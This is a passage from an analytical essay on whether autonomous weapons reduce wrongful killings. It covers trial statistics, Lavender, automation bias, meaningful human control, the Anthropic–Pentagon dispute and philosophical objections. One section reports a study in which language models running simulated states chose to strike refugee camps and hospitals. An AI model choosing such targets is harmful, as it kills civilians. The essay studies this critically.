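Even if those figures are somewhat optimistic, since such figures often come from people who build or use the drones, the improvement in hitting targets is probably large. But in most of these attacks a person still picked the target, and the software only kept the drone pointed at it.

A higher hit rate can lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose an army sends out 100 drones, each at a different vehicle, and its operators have mistaken a civilian vehicle for a military one in 10% of cases. If 15 drones arrive, they hit one or two civilian vehicles; if 75 arrive, they hit seven or eight, even though the operators' judgment is the same. A higher hit rate can also reduce civilian harm, because a jammed drone can fall on someone's house, and an army that needs fewer drones per target may send fewer. Neither of these two effects has much to do with whether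 software picks the right vehicle.

To learn whether machines make fewer wrongful attacks than people, someone would need a record of every object the software considered, which ones it attacked, and what they turned out to be. Neither side seems to have published anything like it. Armies publish videos of successful strikes, but these don't show how often the software attacks the wrong target. Nobody can easily reach a burnt-out van on the front line to find out who was inside, either. For drones that may have chosen their own targets, the public evidence still consists of single cases, such as the attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 and a manufacturer's story about a test near Bakhmut.

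The task is harder than it sounds because soldiers on both sides travel in ordinary vans, pick-up trucks and motorcycles. A camera can reliably recognise a van, but the van's outline doesn't show whether it is carrying mortar shells or civilians. A human pilot has the same problem, though she may know that the village is still inhabited, or that a bread van comes by every morning at nine.

### How many clean tests a claim of safety needs

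An army could try to settle whether machines make fewer wrongful attacks than people by running trials before it deploys any. It can estimate mathematically how many trials it would need.

Let p be the chance that the machine makes a wrongful attack in any one trial, and suppose the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting through n trials without a single failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If the army wants 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below p, a run of n clean trials has to be something that a machine with failure rate p would manage at most 5% of the time:

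(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

This approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

These numbers hold only if the machine never fails during the trials. If it fails once, the army needs 473 trials instead of 299 to rule out a failure rate of 1%. Comparing the machine with people takes even more trials. If the machine makes wrongful attacks 5% of the time and human crews 10%, a fair test would need roughly 435 attacks by each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance. Such a test would be expensive but feasible in a simulator or on a range.

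The bigger problem is the assumption that the trials and errors are independent. Three hundred flights over the same range at midday, towards the same three trucks, are closer to one trial than to three hundred. Software errors also occur together. If one drone mistakes a combine harvester for a rocket launcher, every drone with the same program will too, and all of them may do so in the same harvest week. Human pilots make plenty of mistakes, but these are usually more varied and spread out over time.

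Results from one place may not carry over to another, even if the machine works exactly as before, because the mix of fighters and civilians may differ. Imagine software that correctly identifies 95% of fighters and mistakes 2% of civilians for fighters. In a trench system with 100 fighters and 20 civilians, it would select about 95 fighters and, on average, less than one civilian. In a town with 10 fighters and 500 civilians, it would select 9 or 10 fighters and about 10 civilians, so just over half of its attacks would be wrongful. An error rate is therefore close to meaningless without a description of where it was measured, and this applies to human crews too.

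Trial results reliably predict how a weapon will perform in war only if the cases it meets there resemble those in the trials, and the enemy will look for cases that don't. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who writes about autonomous weapons, describes engineers who trained a system to detect approaching people by having US Marines walk around in front of it. The engineers then challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected, and it detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another dressed up as a fir tree.

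In that case the machine missed people it should have found, which is bad for the army but doesn't harm civilians. Deception can also endanger civilians. If the enemy learns that drones spare ambulances, it may start moving troops in them, and the side using the drones may then delete the rule that protected ambulances. People fall for tricks too, but a sentry who has never heard of the cardboard-box trick can still find it odd that a box is moving towards him.

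It is easier to show that a machine makes fewer wrongful attacks than people when its task is narrow. A weapon that attacks only warships in an area with no other shipping, or only a few types of radar, meets a limited range of objects, and a military can test it against most of them. The claim might well be provable for such a weapon, but the weapon would save few civilians because few would be nearby anyway.

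### Language models choosing targets

So far the machines have been narrow. A typical AI-guided drone uses a small vision program trained on labelled pictures. It draws a box around part of the camera image and attaches a label such as "tank" with a level of confidence. It can't read an order or explain what a hospital is. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do both, and armies want them mainly for analysing intelligence and planning operations. A good result for either kind is very weak evidence about the other.

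In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested how language models choose targets in a simulated crisis. Each simulation had six fictional countries, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On each turn a country could take up to three actions from a list of 30, ranging from sending messages to bombing. Fifteen of the actions were strikes, with five each on military targets, "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and civilian targets (a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city). Drinkall ran 30 simulations for each of three models, with ten each set in Eastern Europe, the Middle East and the South China Sea.

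| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Time mattered more than region, which made little difference to how often the models hit civilian targets. Drinkall gave each type of civilian and dual-use strike an expected number of deaths, based on three real attacks of that type, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The models chose deadlier targets as the crisis went on, and the average expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

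It is easy to overstate these results. A simulation allowed up to 252 actions, so even LLaMA's civilian strikes were probably only one or two in every hundred actions. Half of the options were strikes, which Drinkall admits may have made the models more likely to choose violence. All three models are old by the standards of late 2026, and none had extra training for military use. The most important limit is the lack of a human baseline. We would hope that a staff officer bombs no refugee camps, but Drinkall only suggests comparing the models' choices with people's in future work. Until someone does, we can't conclude from these numbers that language models choose worse than officers would.

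Despite the missing baseline, the results show that the models sometimes chose options explicitly labelled "Refugee Camp" or "Civilian Hospital". Most of the case for machines rests on their recognising targets correctly, but the models made these wrong choices even though the labels had already identified the targets.

### Mistakes and crimes

A wrongful attack can be a mistake, where the attacker would have held fire if he had known who was there, or a crime, where he knew and attacked anyway. Better recognition reduces mistakes but doesn't prevent crimes. It might make crimes easier to commit, since a machine that can reliably tell civilians from soldiers can also follow an order to attack the civilians.

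Arkin argues that a robot won't commit crimes to avenge a dead friend. Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz reply in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) that this misunderstands the worst killing, which was often systematic and cool-headed, carried out by organisations that had sorted people into categories and then processed them. They argue that autonomous weapons reproduce some of the conditions that made such killing possible, by encouraging users to see the people they target as objects and weakening users' sense of being moral agents.

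The massacre at Srebrenica in July 1995 fits that description. Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 Muslim men and boys in a matter of days, using buses, fuel, guarded buildings and multiple execution sites. They later dug up many of the bodies with heavy machinery and moved them. Hatred was widespread, but an outbreak of battlefield rage doesn't explain this level of organization. Keeping killers at a safe distance doesn't prevent crimes either. In May 2025, a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had used drones to hunt civilians around the Ukrainian city of Kherson, and that the killings were crimes against humanity. The pilots were in little danger and could see their victims on video.

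Renic and Schwarz have a good reply to the idea that dispassion makes killing humane. Their reply is weaker against the narrower claim that an army with lawful orders and working courts would commit fewer crimes if fewer frightened and angry young men did the shooting. That claim could be true, and the 2006 survey gives it some support. Their argument does establish that the benefit depends on who gives the orders, because a machine that feels no anger still carries out its commander's policy.

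People can also refuse. During the massacre at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between US troops and a group of villagers, told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked the villagers, and had the villagers flown out. A drone would not have done this. Such cases carry limited weight, because hundreds of villagers died at My Lai anyway, and people who object can be forced to take part. Dražen Erdemović, a soldier at Srebrenica, objected to taking part, but by his account his commander told him he could line up with the victims instead. He then shot about seventy people, by his own estimate. Still, even rare refusals make things harder for a criminal government, which has to find enough willing men, threaten the others and worry about who will talk afterwards, whereas with machines it needs only a few technicians.

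Arkin's ethical governor would block wrongful attacks only while its owner left the software unchanged, and a government planning a massacre would presumably change the settings first.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War, concerns both how reliable the machines are and who may restrict them. According to Anthropic's court filing, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department began using the company's language model, Claude, in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and in September insisted that it be available for "all lawful uses". The company says it agreed to give up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.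 The second restriction mattered because American law doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, so "all lawful uses" would include them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He objected that today's frontier AI systems, the most advanced general-purpose models, are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He did not call autonomous weapons wrong in themselves. He described the partially autonomous weapons in Ukraine as vital to the defence of democracy and thought that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He added that fully autonomous weapons would need oversight and guardrails that don't yet exist, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the AI systems more reliable, but the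 department had not accepted.

Amodei therefore accepts much of the duty-to-use argument but denies, for now, that the machines perform well enough. His judgment deserves some credence because a seller loses money by saying that his product isn't good enough for a customer. But the statement gives no error rates or test results, so outsiders can't check his judgment or tell what result would change his mind. He also contrasts the machines with the critical judgment that American troops "exhibit every day". Some troops certainly do, but the 2006 survey suggests that this comparison overstates how well troops in general judge.

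The Pentagon's reply was mostly about authority. It said it would contract only with companies that accepted any lawful use. It threatened either to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would push its products out of defence work, or to compel its cooperation under the Defense Production Act. Amodei said these threats were contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as indispensable. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on 4 March the Pentagon issued the label under two separate laws.

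Courts have split over the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one of them. She found that the government acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and within the contract. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic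 does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor who openly enforces its restrictions isn't the kind of risk the law is meant to address.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Two weeks later the company announced a discounted deal to supply Claude to civilian agencies and to state and local governments. The deal leaves the Pentagon's designation in place (BusinessToday, *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*). On 18 November the government urged the court to deny the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse,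 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

The appeals court's decision bears on the hope that machines could refuse bad orders, because the majority treated Claude's built-in restrictions as part of what made it a risk to its military customer. The decision did not depend on whether Claude can be trusted to choose targets. The comparison with My Lai is limited, since the Pentagon was asking for lawful uses, not help with crimes. But a company that wants to sell weapons software with firm limits now knows that one large buyer may object to them.

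The dispute also has little direct effect on the drones already in use. A vision program that recognises tanks doesn't need Claude or any other frontier model. Even if Amodei is right about general-purpose models, a narrow program may be good enough for a narrow job, though only testing it on that job would show whether it is.

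## Whether machines can help without deciding

An army has no duty to let a weapon choose targets if a safer option is available. One alternative is a soldier who uses the same recognition software as the weapon. The software can check her choice of target or suggest targets for her to approve. Either kind of help might make her a safer option than the autonomous weapon.

| Arrangement | What the person does | What the software does | How a mistaken attack gets through |
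|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | Chooses the target | Nothing | The person errs |
| Veto only | Chooses the target | Stops the attack if it recognises something protected | The person errs and the software misses it |
| Recommendation | Approves or rejects | Proposes the target | The software errs and the person agrees |
| Full delegation | Activates the weapon | Chooses the target | The software errs |

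### A weapon that can only hold fire

In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) ask why a missile with an advanced seeker couldn't also recognise a red cross and break off its attack. In their design, people choose the target and send it to the weapon. The weapon's software holds a short, fixed list of things to avoid: protected symbols, protected sites such as hospitals, and people who are surrendering. If one of these turns up unexpectedly in the target area, the weapon aborts the attack and keeps a log for later review. They say such software might prevent accidents like the one in which a guided bomb hit a railway bridge as a passenger train was crossing.

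They call this "minimally-just" AI and contrast it with Arkin's ethical governor, which they call "maximally-just". The governor has to work out everything the law permits, including proportionality, while their software only has to recognise a few things the law forbids. They think armies are morally obliged to develop the minimal kind, but that the maximal kind is optional and might even be unethical, because more complicated machine reasoning creates more chances for a fatal error.

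Galliott and Scholz's "moral imperative" is therefore a duty to add restraint to weapons that people aim. It doesn't support letting machines choose targets, since the target always comes from outside the weapon. They present their proposal as a reason to reject the campaign against killer robots, which they take to be seeking a ban on all AI in weapons. But a ban on weapons that select their own targets would not cover the weapons they propose.

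The duty is easy to defend because the software's mistakes rarely make civilians worse off. If it misses a red cross, the missile does what it would have done without the software. If it detects a red cross that isn't there, the army loses an attack. But an aborted missile may hit civilians where it comes down, and a rocket launcher spared by mistake may go on to kill people. Planners might also check less carefully if they expect the weapon to catch their mistakes.

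An enemy might protect its ammunition trucks by painting red crosses on them, though this would be a war crime. Galliott and Scholz reply that the weapon reacts only to protected objects that the planners did not expect. If the planners already know about a symbol and have concluded that it is false, the attack goes ahead. This deals with the trick, but planners who mistake a hospital for a command post can also switch off its protection.

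The number of people the veto would save depends on how many wrongful attacks involve something on the list. In the earlier hypothetical, crews made wrongful attacks 10% of the time and the autonomous weapon 5%. If a veto stopped six in ten of the crews' wrongful attacks, their rate would fall to about 4%, and the autonomous weapon would no longer be safer. If it stopped two in ten, their rate would fall only to about 8%, and the autonomous weapon would still be safer. Two in ten seems more realistic, because most civilians killed by mistake are probably not in a place marked with a red cross or holding up their hands. The autonomous weapon could carry a veto too, but a program that checks its own choices will tend to repeat its mistakes.

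### Twenty seconds per target

An army can also let software propose targets and have a person approve them. The best-known example is Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an account of it in the Israeli magazine +972, relying on six unnamed intelligence officers. UPI (2024), citing the Guardian, reports that the Lavender database had identified 37,000 people as alleged Hamas targets.

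According to the extract in Longreads (2024), officers early in the war didn't have to check why the machine had picked someone, or look at the raw intelligence. One source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp", normally spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the unnamed sources' claims, gives the system's reported accuracy as 90%.

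If that means one in ten people on the list did not belong there, a list of 37,000 would wrongly include about 3,700 people. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could get through the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. Checking that the target is male would catch some obvious errors, but it would miss a man who was listed because he shares a fighter's name or bought a fighter's old phone.

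The Israel Defense Forces rejected this account in a reply to the Guardian. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. It denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of expected civilian harm.

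Parts of the two accounts are compatible, because the IDF describes what its rules require and Abraham's sources describe what officers did. But they conflict over what the software is for. Human Rights Watch (2024) also treats Lavender as a tool that assigns suspicion to people and rates them. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) asks what review follows the machine's initial assessment. This matters because a twenty-second check by one officer would be much less alarming if another officer then spent an hour on the file.

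Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the main fault may lie with those commanders. Accepting a lower level of confidence produces a longer list with more of the wrong people on it, and leaves officers with more mistakes to catch. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judges that the tools served speed more than accuracy, but adds that outsiders can't fully check the claims without access to the systems.

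A supporter of full delegation could reply that if officers rubber-stamp the list, removing them does no harm. That may be true of an officer who really spends 20 seconds on each name, but removing him doesn't take anyone off the list either. An army that wants fewer wrongful attacks would do better to give him more time and the raw intelligence, and accept that it will attack fewer people.

### Why people agree with the machine

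Automation bias is the tendency to trust machine advice too much. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to overlook a danger because no alarm went off. The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, where people reject a machine's advice even though the machine has the better record.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested over-trust with a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with symbols that identified the people in them as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to identify the missing symbol. A robot told them whether it agreed, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned them that it could be wrong, but its responses were actually random.

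| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to kill or spare when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

When the robot agreed with them, almost all participants kept their answer. Because it disagreed half the time, they were correct in roughly 63% of laboratory trials and 53% of online trials, which is worse than they would have done without it.

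The participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues say the task does not resemble real military procedures. Participants also had no way to find out how often the robot was right. If they had known it was good with pictures, it would have been reasonable to listen to it when they only half remembered one. They were at least more reluctant to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round.

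Training may reduce automation bias. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to identify a target, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them reconsider. The cadets showed less automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. The comparison group came from a survey of 9,000 adults in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which found that people's susceptibility varied with their knowledge of AI. The cadets' result is encouraging, but they were volunteers answering a 12-minute survey, without the pressure of having many more targets to approve.

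In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, no participant who had a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But people who distrust a computer's morals can still trust it to identify who or what is there, which is mostly what a system that proposes targets does.

How much a human check is worth depends on how often the person really makes one. Suppose software mistakes a civilian for a fighter with probability m, and a person who looks independently makes the same mistake with probability h. If the person simply defers to the software in a share d of cases, and the errors are otherwise unrelated, the chance that both approve an attack on a civilian is:

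m × [d + (1 − d) × h]

With m at 5% and h at 10%, a person who never defers to the machine reduces the risk to 0.5%. One who defers 60% of the time, about as often as Holbrook's participants, reduces it only to 3.2%, and one who always defers leaves it at 5%. In practice, the machine's and the person's errors are related, because a camouflage net over a farm truck can fool both. Even so, a person who can only reject targets won't add wrongful attacks, unless her presence leads commanders to accept a worse list. Her review does take time, and it means missing some fighters.

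A more accurate machine may also make its supervisor less careful. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites a review that found more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The paper proposes remedies in training, design and procedures. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice. That can't be enough by itself, since the participants in their study had committed to an answer before the robot spoke.

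Teaching officers only to distrust machines would be a mistake. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner, but the crew rejected its output and shot the plane down. A machine with the power to veto the launch might have saved the 290 people on board without having any power to choose targets.

The best evidence for delegating some decisions comes from an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026). People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. This policy might work for recognising warships, but it is poorly suited to recognising fighters, because the enemy tries to create cases where the software is confident and wrong, and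 a mistaken killing is much worse than a mistaken fact-check.

### What counts as control

Campaigners and many governments want weapons to stay under "meaningful human control", but they have not agreed on what this means. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) base their definition on a theory of free will. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. A phobia that stops someone from going outside to help a neighbour doesn't respond to reasons, and a brainwashed person's decisions aren't her own.

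They derive two necessary conditions for control over a machine. The tracking condition requires the whole system, people included, to respond to the relevant facts and human reasons, and to behave differently if these were different. They give the example of a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies in photographs but was detecting snow in the background. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

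A captain could be in control of a warship's defensive gun without approving each shot. For example, she might switch it to automatic during a missile attack on the open sea, with no aircraft nearby. Under those conditions, the gun's targets are the things she has reason to destroy. In this example, she has trained with the gun, knows that it can't tell a friendly jet from a missile, and accepts that she will have to answer for what it hits.

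In another case, the same gun is used near a busy airport. The programmers know that it confuses jets with missiles, but assume that captains will decide when it is safe to use. The captain accepts responsibility, but she has had little training and thinks the gun can tell jets from missiles. Tracking fails because the gun doesn't respond to the fact that an aircraft is friendly. Tracing fails because nobody both understands the gun's limits and feels responsible for its use. Requiring her to press a button whenever a light comes on wouldn't fix either problem.

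This is a better test than asking whether a human is in the loop, but passing it doesn't make an attack right. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful control. In the case of Lavender, if officers approved names without looking at evidence that might have cleared them, the system did not track the reasons for sparing civilians. But if commanders knew the error rate and accepted it, the system may have tracked their reasons rather well. The two conditions don't settle the moral question of which reasons are relevant.

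### When approval comes too late

Missile defence is the strongest case for full delegation. A ship's radar can't detect objects far beyond the horizon, so it detects a missile flying just above the waves late. The radar can first detect the missile at roughly 4.1 × (√r + √s) kilometres, where r and s are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. With the radar at 20 metres and the missile at 5, that is about 27 kilometres. A missile covers that distance in 90 seconds at 300 metres per second, or in 30 seconds at 900. If a gun can hit the slower missile only in its last 1.5 kilometres, the gun has five seconds to hit it.

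One person might be able to handle one incoming missile, but not eight at once. Horowitz (2016) notes in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* that more than two dozen militaries have guns like the Phalanx, which can switch to an automatic mode that the operator can still override. If no friendly or civilian aircraft is nearby, requiring a person to approve each shot in such an attack would leave the crew to die without protecting anyone else.

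The argument applies fairly well to defending a base against rockets or a swarm of drones, because the speed and direction of these targets reveal a good deal about them. It applies poorly to people. Someone 300 metres from a guard post needs more than three minutes to walk there, or most of a minute to sprint. A car bomber is the hardest case, because he can cover the distance in 20 seconds, but a remotely operated robot could wait at the post as safely as Arkin's autonomous one.

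An army on the offensive is often short of time by choice, unlike a ship's captain facing an incoming missile. Kahn and colleagues report that the US military used its Maven software extensively in the war against Iran, getting information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days and helping it to attack thousands of targets. Earlier, 20 people in an Army unit used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000. If 20 people can't review so many targets properly, the army can add reviewers or attack more slowly.

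### When jamming cuts the link

When jamming cuts a drone's radio link, the drone can abandon the attack, continue towards the target its pilot chose, or look for a new target. Abandoning the attack wastes the drone and may leave an enemy gun firing. Continuing is often the better choice, as hit rates reported from Ukraine suggest, and the software doesn't have to choose a target because the pilot has already chosen one. Armies can sometimes avoid the problem by controlling drones through long fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming doesn't affect, although the cables limit the drones' range and can snag.

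Only a drone that looks for a new target needs full delegation. The case for it is reasonable when the targets are distinctive military vehicles, the area is small, and the civilians have left. An army attacked by a column of tanks may have no other way to stop them if every radio link fails. Even then, a person can choose the area, the type of vehicle, and when the drone must stop searching.

Sparrow told Jacobin that machines will make more and more decisions about targets unless people band together to stop it. The step from following a tank to finding one may look small to an engineer, since both use the same camera and much of the same software. The step is big when the targets are people on foot, because jamming doesn't make it any easier to tell a fighter from a policeman or a farmer guarding his sheep.

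A veto like Galliott and Scholz's would be especially valuable if the pilot chose a man as the target and he surrendered after the link failed. The software would have a second or two of video from a shaking camera to tell whether he was raising his hands in surrender or shielding his face. If it can't do that reliably, jamming is a much weaker reason to let drones finish attacks on people than on vehicles.

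## Killing without moral judgment and the dignity of the person killed

Suppose engineers build a weapon that recognises surrender from shaky camera footage, spares hospitals, and makes fewer wrongful attacks than the best human crew. Many people would still object to letting it choose whom to kill. Some object because the machine has no conscience and no reasons of its own. Others object on behalf of the person killed, because they think only another person should make that decision. Reducing errors doesn't resolve either objection, so both challenge the last premise of the duty-to-use argument, that no other objection outweighs the harm the weapon would prevent.

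### Whether anyone can write moral judgment down as rules

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for an objection to autonomous weapons that better engineering couldn't remove, and preferably one that wouldn't apply to self-driving cars as well. Their paper, *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, begins with an argument about rules. John Danaher, who writes about the ethics of technology, lays it out in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015):

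1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if someone can reduce moral judgment to a complete list of principles.
2. Nobody can do that.
3. Therefore, no machine can exercise moral judgment.

To reach a conclusion about weapons, Purves and his colleagues also need the premise that whoever kills in war must be capable of moral judgment. They take it from just war theory, which holds that fighters should understand moral reasons and respond to them.

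They rely on philosophers such as John McDowell for the claim that nobody can write the list. McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle the code, there would be cases where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgment works by general principles at all.

An army might let a drone attack anyone carrying a rifle in a certain valley. But Sparrow points out in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that men in many parts of the world carry weapons as a matter of honour, so the programmers might add that the man must be heading for the front. Then a shepherd with a rifle might take his flock that way, or a wounded fighter might crawl in that direction because his own side's doctors are there. The programmers can write exceptions for both, but they will eventually meet a case they didn't think of. If McDowell is right, a good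 sergeant copes with such cases without having a longer list of rules.

The premise that a machine needs such a list seemed more plausible in 2015 than it does now. Even then, Danaher objected that a machine could work out its own principles from many examples, and that engineers might one day copy a human brain in software. Today's language models do learn from examples, and they can discuss moral problems for which nobody wrote them a rule. That doesn't mean they judge well; the models in Drinkall's simulated crisis, which had no finished code of ethics either, sometimes chose to strike refugee camps. But engineers can try to improve a model's judgment without first turning morality into a list.

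Purves and his colleagues could also argue that moral judgment requires something else that no computer can have. They mention consciousness, practical wisdom, and the ability to adjust one's principles and intuitions until they fit together, without saying which is necessary. If they are right, they say, their conclusion holds for all future AI, in every possible world that contains minds and morality. On Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher accepts that the argument would then be an objection in principle, but he thinks it rests on very uncertain metaphysics. He also notes that people who say what AI can never do tend to be proved wrong. The argument will persuade few governments to give up a useful weapon, because it depends on a disputed theory of mind.

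Some weapons don't need to make moral judgments. A ship's gun set to automatic on the open sea only has to recognise a missile, because the captain has already made the judgment. The argument matters much more when the rightness of an attack depends on what happens after activation, as it usually does when the target is a person. It is therefore a better argument for the ICRC's proposal to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people than for a ban on all autonomous weapons.

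A machine without moral judgment might also behave just as a person with good judgment would. Purves and his colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake. A drone makes an empirical mistake if it takes a spade for a rifle, a moral mistake if it correctly identifies a wounded soldier and shoots him anyway, and a practical mistake if it reaches the right decision but fires too late. They accept that machines might make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgment who still picks the wrong target 20% of the time, because he is slow and misreads what he sees, and a machine with no moral judgment that picks the wrong target 5% of the time. In a hundred attacks, the machine would make fifteen fewer wrongful ones. If the army sent the soldier, it would be hard to explain why to the people the machine would have spared. Purves and his colleagues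 take this objection seriously, and their main reply is a separate argument about the killer's reasons.

### Soldiers who kill lawfully for bad reasons

They argue that even a machine that always attacked the right targets would not attack them for the right reasons. On the usual philosophical accounts, someone who acts for a reason has a belief and a desire that explain the act, or at least sees something as counting in its favour. These states of mind probably require consciousness. If so, a drone that attacks a tank never does so because the tank threatens a village, although the people who sent the drone may have had that reason.

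To show that reasons for killing matter, Purves and his colleagues describe two imaginary soldiers. One is a racist who joins a just war of defence because he hates the invaders' ethnic group. He follows all the rules and kills only enemy soldiers, but he kills them out of hatred. The other is a sociopath who isn't cruel but doesn't care that he is killing people. Most of us would be uneasy about sending either man to war, and a machine is rather like the sociopath. Armies do recruit some sociopaths, but Purves and his colleagues see a difference between failing to screen out a few and deploying large numbers of them as a matter of policy.

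Suppose the racist shoots an enemy soldier who is advancing on a village. The dead man was a legitimate target, and it isn't obvious that he was wronged more than if a decent soldier had shot him. Our unease may instead come from thinking badly of the racist's character and worrying that next week he will shoot a prisoner. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) describes two traditions in moral philosophy that disagree about such cases. One goes back to Thomas Aquinas and judges a killing by the killer's intentions, while the other judges it by whether the target had become liable to attack, for example by posing an unjust threat. Armies mostly seem to follow the second. They prosecute a soldier who shoots a prisoner, but not one who shoots an armed enemy in battle and is privately glad to have avenged a friend.

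The objection can also support autonomous weapons, as Purves and Jenkins later acknowledged in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, written with the military ethicist Michael Skerker. They point out that a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would be a reason to replace them with machines. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) goes further, arguing that such a machine is preferable even to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right reasons.

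That conclusion depends on whether we want those who kill to have good motives or only to lack bad ones. Suppose nine soldiers in ten kill for the right reasons and one kills out of hatred. Machines have no motives, so they do better than the soldiers if we only want to avoid bad motives, but worse if we want good ones. Purves and his colleagues' argument requires that we want good ones. The sociopath gives it some support, since his lack of good motives bothers us even though he feels no hatred.

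They regard this as a reason that always counts against using autonomous weapons but that other reasons can outweigh, for instance if machines make far fewer mistakes. The objection applies to a smart landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians, because it chooses whom to kill, but not to an ordinary landmine. Purves and his colleagues accept this and add that the smart mine could still be better overall. But it is strange that the objection gives any reason to prefer the mine that can't tell soldiers from civilians.

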